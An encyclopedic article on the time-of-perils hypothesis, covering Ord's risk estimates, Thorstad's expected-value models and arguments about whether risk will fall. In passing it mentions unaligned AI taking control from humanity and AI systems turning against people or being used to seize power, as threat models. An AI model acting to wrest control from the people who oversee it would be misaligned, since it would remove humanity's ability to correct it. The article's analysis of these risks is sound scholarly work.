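# The time-of-perils hypothesis about existential risk, applied to AI

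## The hypothesis and its origins

The time-of-perils hypothesis claims that the danger of human extinction, or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is high now but will stay high for only a short stretch of history, then fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan supplied the phrase in 1994. The idea has since become common among people who study threats to human survival, and lately among people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them expect AI to be both the largest source of the danger and the means of ending it.

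Philosophers became interested in the hypothesis through a dispute about priorities. Many of them hold that reducing the chance of extinction is worth astronomically more than, say, relieving poverty. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad replies that anyone who also thinks the present danger is very great can justify this view only by assuming something like the time-of-perils hypothesis, which he thinks is poorly supported.

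### Existential risk and per-century risk

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but he also includes a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way back. The loss of potential must be drastic and permanent, so a war that killed four billion people and set science back a thousand years would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants could eventually rebuild. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord credits the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by his colleague Nick Bostrom.

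Existential risk is usually estimated per century, as the probability r of an existential catastrophe in a given century if none has happened before. If r stays the same, humanity's chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. Thorstad uses 20% to represent a pessimistic view of r. At that level, humanity has about a 33% chance of surviving five centuries and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty. If r is 0.1%, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 90%.

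### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now, will stay high only briefly, and will then be very low. In Thorstad's notation, risk stays at a high level r during a perilous period of N centuries, then drops to a much lower post-peril level r_l for as long as humanity lasts.

People can accept part of the hypothesis and reject the rest. A pessimist may agree that risk is high now but expect it to stay high until something kills everyone. An optimist may think risk is already low, so there is no time of perils to escape. Others may expect risk to fall, but not as far as the hypothesis requires. If risk fell from 20% a century to 1%, humanity would still have only a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, a short time for a species that is already 200,000 years old. So "very low" has to mean far below 1% a century, and a defender of the hypothesis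 needs a reason to expect risk to fall that far and stay there.

### From Sagan to Ord

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagines a progression that might occur on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent species discovers science, which lets it save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and so "safely pass through the time of perils"; others perish. Sagan offered this as conjecture, and could hardly have done more without other civilisations to observe. Still, the story contains the whole hypothesis, and it attributes the survivors' eventual safety to their self-restraint.

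In the same part of the book, Carl Sagan estimates that the dangerous period will last a few centuries, and calculates that a visitor arriving on Earth at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of arriving during it. He also points out that the technology that lets a species destroy itself also lets it travel to other planets, so the danger and one possible escape from it arrive together. He attributes the danger to humans having "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", a view that Ord adopts and Thorstad disputes.

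In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a greater moral difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the death of the last 1% would also destroy the entire future of humanity. His comparison does not specify how long that future would be. If the survivors' descendants faced a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, killing the last 1% would probably cut off only a few centuries of history, so the force of his point depends a good deal on later risk being low.

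Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the claim that risk is high now to a wide public in *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave present civilisation odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving to 2100, and Michael Aird included the figure in a 2020 database of such estimates. Civilisation could collapse without humanity permanently losing its potential, so Rees's estimate does not imply a 50% existential risk, though people often list it beside estimates of existential risk.

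Ord's book is the fullest statement of the idea. He opens his first chapter with Sagan's passage and calls the time of perils the Precipice. He dates its start to the first atomic bomb in 1945, when humanity's threat to itself first exceeded the threat from nature. He draws much of his evidence from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Aboard one Soviet submarine, the captain and the political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships. Only the refusal of the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard, stopped them. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would escalate to nuclear war between 10% and 50%, but adds that such a war would be far from certain to end humanity or civilisation.

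Ord argues that the period of high risk must be short because humanity could not survive it for long. With a risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16%, and the chance of lasting twenty-five is about 1%. Given the one in six, this is a good argument that the period is short, but it doesn't show that risk will later be very low, because the period could end in either safety or catastrophe. Ord's reason for thinking people can bring the risk down is that human action causes the greatest risks and so can address them. The argument for a short period is also weaker if the risk is lower. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord allowed that with a risk of only 1% the period could perhaps go on for a very long time.

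### The hinge of history

Parfit returned to the future of humanity in *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people act wisely over the next few centuries. Later writers have distinguished the danger of this period from its decisiveness. The time-of-perils hypothesis is about the level of risk, while the hinge-of-history claim is that people alive now are unusually well placed, perhaps better placed than anyone before or after them, to affect how the whole future goes.

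A time could be influential without being dangerous, for example if the founders of a first world government were about to settle the values of every later society and all their options were tolerable. It could also be dangerous without being very influential, if the people in it could do nothing about the danger. The present is both if risk is high now, people can reduce it, and it will be very low ever after, because the present generation can then protect the future in a way that later generations will not need to. Ord believes we live in such a time. "What we do now will define the whole future", he says in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, a podcast interview. Sagan wrote much the same in 1994: "Our leverage on the future is high just now."

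William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, has questioned the hinge claim since 2019. He mainly argues that history contains so many times that the chance of this one being the most influential starts out tiny, and only very strong evidence should raise it much. According to Aird, he also put existential risk this century at 1%, far below Ord's figure. Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday Rings Twice* (2019) examines a more pessimistic argument from the same improbability. If we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live, perhaps we should become more confident that humanity will not outlast the present era, since we would matter less without a long future to shape. Someone who accepts this argument can still believe in the present peril but has less reason to expect a safe future after it. Sagan had also noticed the improbability,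 which he put at 1 in 10 million, but took it only as a sign of how extraordinary the moment was.

### Ord's estimates

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the twentieth century at about 1 in 100 and in this century at about 1 in 6, "Russian roulette". He expects it to rise in each successive century if power goes on outgrowing wisdom. His breakdown covers the next hundred years:

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
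|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate of natural risk has the best evidence behind it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 2 in a billion, so the true figure is almost certainly far lower. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI are too new to have a comparable track record, so Ord relies on judgement for those. He asks readers to treat his numbers as showing only the right order of magnitude. The numbers also allow for humanity's likely efforts to respond, and would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business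 as usual.

Other people's guesses vary widely. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, while the median on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019 was 1%. Aird warns that many of the people whose estimates are in his database had probably seen one another's numbers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

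Ord also gives an estimate for the whole of the future, which bears more directly on the hypothesis than the one in six does. He puts at about 1 in 2 the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential. On his figures humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of getting through this century. For the overall chance to come out at one half, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe after that must be at least 3 in 5, because 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2. That leaves a risk of 40% at most for all later centuries put together. (At most, because humanity might avoid catastrophe and still fall short of its potential.)

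Spread over a long future, a 40% risk becomes very small in each century. Mammal species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and an even spread over that span gives a risk of roughly 1 in 20,000 per century. Over the billion years for which Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable, it gives roughly 1 in 20 million. A steady risk of 1% per century would add up to 40% in about 5,000 years. Even 1 in 20,000 is only half the risk Ord currently assigns to natural causes, so humanity would have to become safer from volcanoes and asteroids as well as from human-caused risks. The risk need not be spread evenly. If the Precipice lasts another two or three centuries, much of the 40% would fall in that period, leaving even less for later centuries. Anyone who accepts Ord's even odds and expects a long future has in effect accepted the time-of-perils hypothesis.

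### How AI moved to the centre

The idea developed out of concern about nuclear war. In Ord's table, however, unaligned AI (AI whose goals do not match human interests) is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, and it accounts for more than half of the total risk. He reasons that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and that machines with greater abilities might take control from them. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI is the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future.

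AI is important to the hypothesis both because of the size of the risk it poses and because it could reduce risk. A sufficiently capable AI that reliably pursued what humanity intends might protect it from pandemics, war and other AI systems. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) describes a version of the hypothesis that Bernard considers influential among people who focus on AI risk. In this version, misaligned AI is the main source of present danger, and aligned AI is the main means by which risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Bernard gives this version a low credence. Its best-known defender is the researcher Carl Shulman, whose reasons for expecting risk to approach zero "within a few centuries" appear in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*. They include aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI, and AI police systems that enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction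 for billions of years. Shulman thus expects machines to provide much of the restraint that Sagan thought surviving civilizations would exercise themselves.

AI has also shortened the expected timescale. Sagan and Ord wrote of centuries, but Dario Amodei writes of years in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems. His title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks AI of that power could be one or two years away, but grants that it could take considerably longer. The dangers he describes include AI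 systems that turn against people, AI-assisted biological weapons, and the use of AI to seize political power.

Amodei, then, agrees with the hypothesis about the present, and an adolescence by definition ends. He says much less about what follows. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes the advances in medicine, neuroscience and economic development that powerful AI might bring to a civilisation that handled the risks well. Those advances could make life better, but a world that had cured most diseases could still face a 1% existential risk every century. Amodei gives no estimate of the per-century risk after the transition and no argument that it would stay very low for thousands of years.

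## Why the value of reducing existential risk depends on the hypothesis

The case for what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis depends heavily on how much risk remains after the dangerous period. The thesis is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value. (Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.) Many people who accept the thesis also think existential risk is high this century. The two beliefs seem to fit together, since people usually have more reason to act against a likely threat than an unlikely one.

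In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if existential risk is high and will stay high, humanity probably has a short future, so preventing a catastrophe this century saves only a little. He grants his opponents' assumptions that we should add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, rank actions by expected value and count future people as much as present ones. People who reject those assumptions may have further reasons to doubt that reducing existential risk is so valuable, but his argument doesn't depend on those reasons.

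### The Simple Model

Thorstad started from a model by Ord, the best-known defender of the time-of-perils hypothesis. Ord presented it in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), where the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and used it to work out which extra assumptions would make the value vast. Tom Adamczewski explained the model at greater length in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017), and Ord later put a condensed version in appendix E of *The Precipice*. Thorstad's working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credited the model to both men. The final paper credits only Ord, which agrees with Adamczewski's own view, but a *Summary* by the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where Thorstad wrote the working paper, names both.

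The model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same existential risk, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the world, V[W], is then the value of each century multiplied by the chance that humanity survives to the end of it:

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

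If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk stays at 0.1%.

Now suppose someone takes an action X that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and then faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The value of the action is therefore

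V[X] = fr × v/r = fv

The risk r has cancelled out, so on this model halving the risk is worth the same whether pessimists or optimists are right about its size. A cut from 20% to 10% gives humanity an extra 10% chance of a future worth 5v, while a cut from 2% to 1% gives it an extra 1% chance of a future worth 50v. Both cuts are worth 0.5v, the value of half a century.

The value of X also cannot exceed v, even if X removes this century's risk entirely. That limit is still large. Eight billion people living for a century amount to 800 billion years of life, so a 10% cut in the risk would be worth 80 billion years. But few projects could cut the risk by anything close to 10%. Thorstad considers one that cuts it by a trillionth, which by the same arithmetic is worth less than ten months of one person's life. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. On this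 model, work on existential risk may still be a good use of money, but it has to compete with other causes on cost and effectiveness, because the size of the future no longer guarantees that it does the most good.

### Repairs that fail

Thorstad next changes the assumptions one at a time to see whether a pessimist can recover the astronomical value thesis.

Measuring risk reduction in percentage points instead of fractions makes things worse for the pessimist. A pessimist might first ask for this change because halving a 20% risk could be much harder than halving a 2% risk, so removing one percentage point from each might be a fairer comparison. If an action lowers risk from r to r − f, its value becomes fv/r. Taking one point off a 20% risk is then worth 0.05v, and taking one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v, so the pessimist should value the same reduction at a tenth of what the optimist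 does.

Another possibility is that people can reduce risk beyond their own century. They might found institutions that last for several hundred years. But in the Simple Model, eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth only Nv, so a few centuries of perfect safety are worth a few centuries of human life. Thorstad then supposes an action that cuts risk by the fraction f in every century, forever. Its value is

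V[X] = (v/r) × f/(1 − f)

At a starting risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The second figure is surprisingly small for such a large cut because the remaining risk of 2% per century means humanity would last only about fifty centuries on average. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%. Thorstad says he knows of no proposed action that would eliminate existential risk for all time, though some people hope that an aligned superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work) would come close.

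The most promising repair is to let later centuries be worth more than this one, because they may contain more people with longer and better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth 10v, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth 100v. In an appendix he adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume it occupies would grow with the cube of time. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth fv/r under linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r^2 under quadratic growth and fv(r^2 − 6r + 6)/r^3 under cubic growth. For a 10% cut, the results are as follows:

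| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of cutting risk for everyone, but far more for optimists. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% per century should value the cut about 10,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. The pessimist gains little because the most valuable centuries come late, and at 20% per century humanity would probably not survive to see them. Thorstad doesn't say exactly how large a value must be to count as astronomical, and 60.5v is not trivial, but it is tiny beside the millions and billions that an optimist gets from the same growth.

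Thorstad does not model a change to the remaining assumption, that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, but he expects that it would not make reducing existential risk more important. That seems right if the survivors would have lives worth living, because preventing the catastrophe would then preserve less value than preventing extinction. But it seems wrong for a permanent dystopia in which most lives were worse than no life at all. Preventing that would be worth more than preventing extinction, and it is one of the outcomes people fear from the misuse of AI.

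### What a time of perils adds

All these repairs fail for a pessimist because a constant 20% risk leaves little chance of a long future. The time-of-perils hypothesis removes that obstacle. Thorstad counts this century as the first of the N perilous ones. Once humanity reaches safety, its future has the value that the Simple Model gives for the post-peril risk r_l:

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The value of cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then

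V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE

As before, the action raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving allows humanity to live through more of the perilous period, and that benefit is worth fv[1 − (1 − r)^N]. It is always less than fv, the value of the action in the Simple Model, so it stays modest whatever happens later. Surviving also gives humanity a chance of reaching safety. To get there, it must also survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), and the future it then reaches is worth V_SAFE. Multiplying these together gives fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor" because any astronomical value has to come from it. (The main text of the preprint mislabels the whole expression V[W], the value of the world. The appendix and the 2022 working paper correctly label it V[X].)

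With a perilous risk of 20% and a 10% cut, Thorstad gets these values:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_l = 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| r_l = 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| r_l = 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The largest value, 160v, is easy to check. A 10% cut in a 20% risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the other perilous century, and a future at 0.01% risk is worth 9,999v. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.8 by 9,999 gives about 160. (The preprint's text gives 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but at that level the formula and the table both give 16.)

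For the action to be worth a great deal, the perilous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. Even if risk falls from 20% to 1% after only two perilous centuries, a 10% cut is worth just 1.6v. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the value is 0.1v at every level of later risk in the table, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it.

Thorstad uses two cases to illustrate the importance of N, the length of the time of perils. In one, a person has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if they survive it. In the other, a person faces the same daily chance for a whole year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on getting through the weekend, since the chance of surviving both days is 64%. The second person has practically no chance of surviving the year, and would do better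 to make their remaining days as happy as possible. If the time of perils is long, humanity is more like the second person.

People who expect AI to end the danger usually expect a shorter perilous period than any in Thorstad's table. If the peril ends within this century, N is 1, and a 10% cut is worth 200v at a post-peril risk of 0.01%. Many of them also expect the later risk to be far below 0.01%. If it is 1 in 20 million per century, as Ord's even odds implied over a billion years, a 10% cut is worth about 320,000v with two perilous centuries, 5,800v with twenty, and 7v with fifty. So even an extremely safe future adds little to the case for reducing risk now if humanity must first survive fifty centuries at 20% risk per century.

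A short perilous period also changes the effect of pessimism. The crucial factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N. If N is 1, doubling the risk doubles the factor, as common sense would suggest. If N is 5, the factor rises with the risk until the risk reaches 20%, and then falls. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore applies to people who expect the danger to last, but not to someone with good reasons to think it will be over in a century or two.

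The formula applies only to actions that affect this century alone, and this limitation matters more in a time of perils than in the Simple Model. Suppose the perilous period lasts ten centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.01%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 26.9v, but a 10% cut in the risk of all ten perilous centuries is worth about 300v, because it raises the chance of reaching safety from 10.7% to 13.7%. An action's value therefore depends heavily on how long its effects last. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cover actions whose effects last for different lengths of time, more complicated patterns of risk, and other kinds of growth in value.

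### If the future could be a billion times better

The growth models above may still be too cautious. Under quadratic growth, the twentieth century from now is worth 400v, but a civilisation that learned to use the resources of the solar system could do much better. Its value might grow quickly and then level off far above today's. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports estimates by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that the Earth could support about 10^10 lives per century, the solar system 10^19 and the Milky Way 10^25. If value is proportional to the number of lives, a century in a full solar system would be worth about a billion times as much as a century on a full Earth.

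A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each century is worth v for the next M centuries and Kv after that, while the risk stays at r forever. The reasoning used for the time of perils gives

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^M] + fKv(1 − r)^M

With K at one billion, a constant 20% risk and a 10% cut, the action is worth about 11 million v if the higher level arrives after ten centuries, about 1,400v if it arrives after fifty, and only 0.12v if it arrives after a hundred. A fast enough rise in value can therefore make reducing risk astronomically valuable even if risk otherwise stays constant.

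This is an exception to Thorstad's argument, and his own figures suggest it. He recalculates the number of expected future lives assuming that a 20% risk lasts forever and that humanity fills the available space from the start. He gets 4 × 10^10 lives for the Earth and 4 × 10^19 for the solar system. He correctly observes that at such high risk the totals barely exceed what the space can hold in a single century, but a century in a full solar system would contain as many lives as a billion centuries on a full Earth.

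*High risk, low reward* models exponential growth, in which value rises by the same proportion every century, but not growth that levels off. If value grows by 20% per century and the risk is also 20%, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.6v. But if value grows by 25% or more per century, growth fully offsets the risk and the expected value of the future is infinite. A rate of 25% per century is only about 0.2% a year, far below the world economy's recent growth.

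Thorstad replies that exponential growth cannot go on indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, today's average income of $12,000 would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. He adds that value need not grow in proportion to wealth. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad, but that doesn't make his wellbeing a million times higher. These are good reasons to reject endless exponential growth, but they have less force against growth that eventually stops, since a billionfold increase takes little more than a thousand years at 2% a year. Anyone relying on such an increase would still need to explain how it would produce more lives, or better ones, in roughly the same proportion.

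Thorstad's replies about population are more damaging to the objection. He thinks a civilisation would have to be unusually determined to expand in every direction at once for many centuries. The expansion would also have to begin soon, because a constant 20% risk quickly makes later gains unlikely. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projection Thorstad uses, assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and calculate that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills everyone first. On that projection, later centuries would contain fewer people than this one, and even v would overstate the value of most of them.

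Thorstad also discusses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that is very favourable to expansion. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on something like global health work, which produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life in full health), with spending it to slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that humanity will then spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival does more good if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would need about a thousand years to fill each new world before they had much reason to move on, which slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The risk must then be below about 0.145% per century. Both figures are far below the 20% that pessimists accept, so on Tarsney's assumptions interstellar growth cannot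 justify pessimists' spending on survival unless the risk falls.

The population replies make a billionfold rise within ten centuries look unlikely, but they do not exclude it. Fertility projections extend present trends over centuries in which much could change, and Thorstad himself advises a healthy degree of uncertainty about them. He also leaves out digital minds, which might multiply in different ways from humans. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that value rises a billionfold after ten centuries, a 10% cut in the risk is still worth about 11,000v at a constant risk of 20%. But a society capable of such growth would have technology that could greatly raise or lower the risk, so it is hard to believe that the growth would happen while the risk stayed at 20%. The time-of-perils hypothesis is the simplest way for a pessimist to defend the astronomical value thesis, though not strictly the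 only one.

### Estimates that leave out background risk

Many of the largest published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk assume that humanity will be safe later. Thorstad criticises several of them in *Three mistakes*, which the journal *Ethics* published as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). One mistake is ignoring population dynamics, as estimates that assume a fully populated solar system do. The others concern the treatment of risk.

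In a well-known example, Nick Bostrom imagines that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes about 10^16 future lives. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that the risk in this calculation is the total over the whole billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it would have to be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%. A tiny reduction in the total risk could therefore require an enormous reduction in every century, and people alive today have little control over the risk in most of those centuries.

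Bostrom's arithmetic works if the time-of-perils hypothesis is true and the peril ends within this century. Slightly raising humanity's chance of surviving this century then raises its chance of having nearly the whole future by the same amount. With N at 1 and r_l close to zero, the time-of-perils formula is almost exactly Bostrom's multiplication. Thorstad mostly leaves the hypothesis aside in this paper, so his objection applies to anyone who multiplies a reduction in risk by the value of the whole future without giving a reason to expect later safety.

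He makes a similar complaint about a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the risk from engineered or natural disease. They consider spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, and assume that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if humanity survives. One of their three models, which puts the risk of such an extinction at 0.005% to 0.014% per century, gives a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. But preventing a pandemic does nothing about AI, nuclear war or other dangers that might end humanity soon afterwards. Thorstad calls this remaining risk background risk. When he adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000.

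For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. In another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, biological risk is much higher, between 0.5% and 2% per century. Even with that model, Thorstad gets a cost of $250 to $1,000 per year of life once he includes the background risk and limits the effect to this century. But his corrections depend heavily on pessimism. If the total risk is 1% per century and the spending reduces biological risk in every century, the model with the lower biological risk still gives $18 to $50, the same as before.

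The post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disputes these corrections and begins from an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 people. That estimate would still be enormous after many corrections, but not after accounting for a 20% existential risk in every century. The expected number of future people can be an appreciable share of 10^52 only if there is at least some chance that risk will fall close to zero and stay there.

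Pessimists about existential risk need more than evidence of present danger to support the time-of-perils hypothesis. Thorstad points out that they think risk is high because people have developed technologies of unprecedented destructive power, and that future technologies will probably be far more powerful. On that evidence alone, risk could just as easily go up. Someone who expects it to fall from 20% to 0.01% per century, a factor of 2,000, needs a separate reason to think that humanity will soon learn to control what it invents.

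## Thorstad's objections to the arguments from wisdom, economic growth and space settlement

Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to gain that control. In an online discussion of his working paper, he said that, according to the hypothesis, existential risk was moderate for a while, has risen recently, is still growing, and will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. He thought that without a specific reason to expect the fall, most people would give such a story a probability of less than one in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog, Reflective Altruism, he distinguishes the complaint that claims of this kind are implausible before anyone looks at the evidence from the complaint that the evidence for them is insufficient.

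One reader replied that the alternatives are odd too. Humanity has survived for a long time, so existential risk used to be low. If it is high now, the reader saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high than to come down. People who survive a fever or a gunshot usually return to their normal risk of death, and hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one in four chance of dying. The reader admitted that risks seldom fall far below their old level afterwards. But a return to the old level would be enough to matter. Ord's estimate of natural risk is the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table, and cutting risk is worth most at that level.

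A second reader pointed out that other patterns, such as slow oscillation or rare and sudden jumps, would favour continued high risk. The same reader doubted that the exercise was worth much, because technology causes the danger and nobody can predict the danger's course without thinking about technology. That seems right, and it weakens Thorstad's one in a billion figure as much as the reply. General patterns can't settle whether risk will fall, so the case for the hypothesis depends on finding something that would lower it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three candidates.

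### Growing wiser

If the danger comes from having power without wisdom, as Sagan thought, more wisdom should reduce it. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity as a whole might become much more patient even if the average person does not.

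Thorstad's main objection to the argument from wisdom is that it lacks a mechanism. Neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what wisdom consists of, why it should increase sharply, or how it would cut existential risk quickly and by a large factor. The trends Bostrom cites are familiar and moderate, and he did not claim that they would end the danger.

Thorstad uses unity as an example of how much a particular virtue might help. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, while each nation now cares mostly about its own people. He says that many nations contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each one considers by at most twenty. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. His population figure is wrong, since only India and China have more than 5%. The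 United States has about 4%, which gives a factor of about 24, and Britain has less than 1%, which gives a factor of more than 100. For the largest powers, though, twenty is about right or too high.

If risk fell in proportion to this extra concern, it would drop from 20% to 1% per century. At that level, a 10% cut is worth only 1.6v even if the perilous period lasts two centuries. But risk need not fall in proportion to concern. Engineers have often made machines thousands of times less likely to fail without caring thousands of times more about failure.

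Thorstad's calculation, which counts citizens, also leaves out international rivalry. Countries build nuclear weapons largely because they fear one another. A united world would lose that motive and would also care more about the consequences, so unity could prevent some dangers from arising. But this would take a much deeper union than the United Nations or a trade agreement provides, and Ord does not explain how humanity would achieve one.

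Thorstad's other example is patience. Governments could become more patient by giving future generations a voice, and some already have commissioners or citizens' assemblies for this purpose. He doubts that such reforms could persuade a mostly impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the distant future. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

A pessimist could answer that people need little patience at first. If the risk is 20% per century, someone with fifty years left to live has about a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the catastrophe, which is reason enough to act. But at 0.1% per century, the same person's chance is about 1 in 2,000, well below the chance of dying in a road accident. Self-interest could greatly reduce the risk, but it would weaken as the risk fell, and the further reduction the hypothesis requires would have to come from concern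 for later generations.

### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Thorstad considers an economic argument one of the best for the hypothesis. It starts with the environment, where some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough, a pattern known as an environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a ruined environment, so they spend more on protecting it. Thorstad accepts that pollution will not fall fast enough to prevent serious climate damage, but thinks the decline may prevent the 10 to 20°C of warming that could threaten human survival.

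In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to existential risk, extending a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Some people in his model produce consumption goods, C, and others produce safety goods, H:

C = A^α L_c  and  H = B^α L_h

Here A and B are the levels of technology in the two sectors, L_c and L_h are the numbers of workers, and α is a positive constant that sets how much technology adds to output. Existential risk at any time is

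δC^ε H^(−β)

where δ sets the overall scale of the risk, ε sets how strongly consumption increases it, and β sets how strongly safety goods reduce it. Risk falls whenever the growth rate of safety goods is more than ε/β times the growth rate of consumption. If ε is twice β, for example, the output of safety goods has to grow more than twice as fast.

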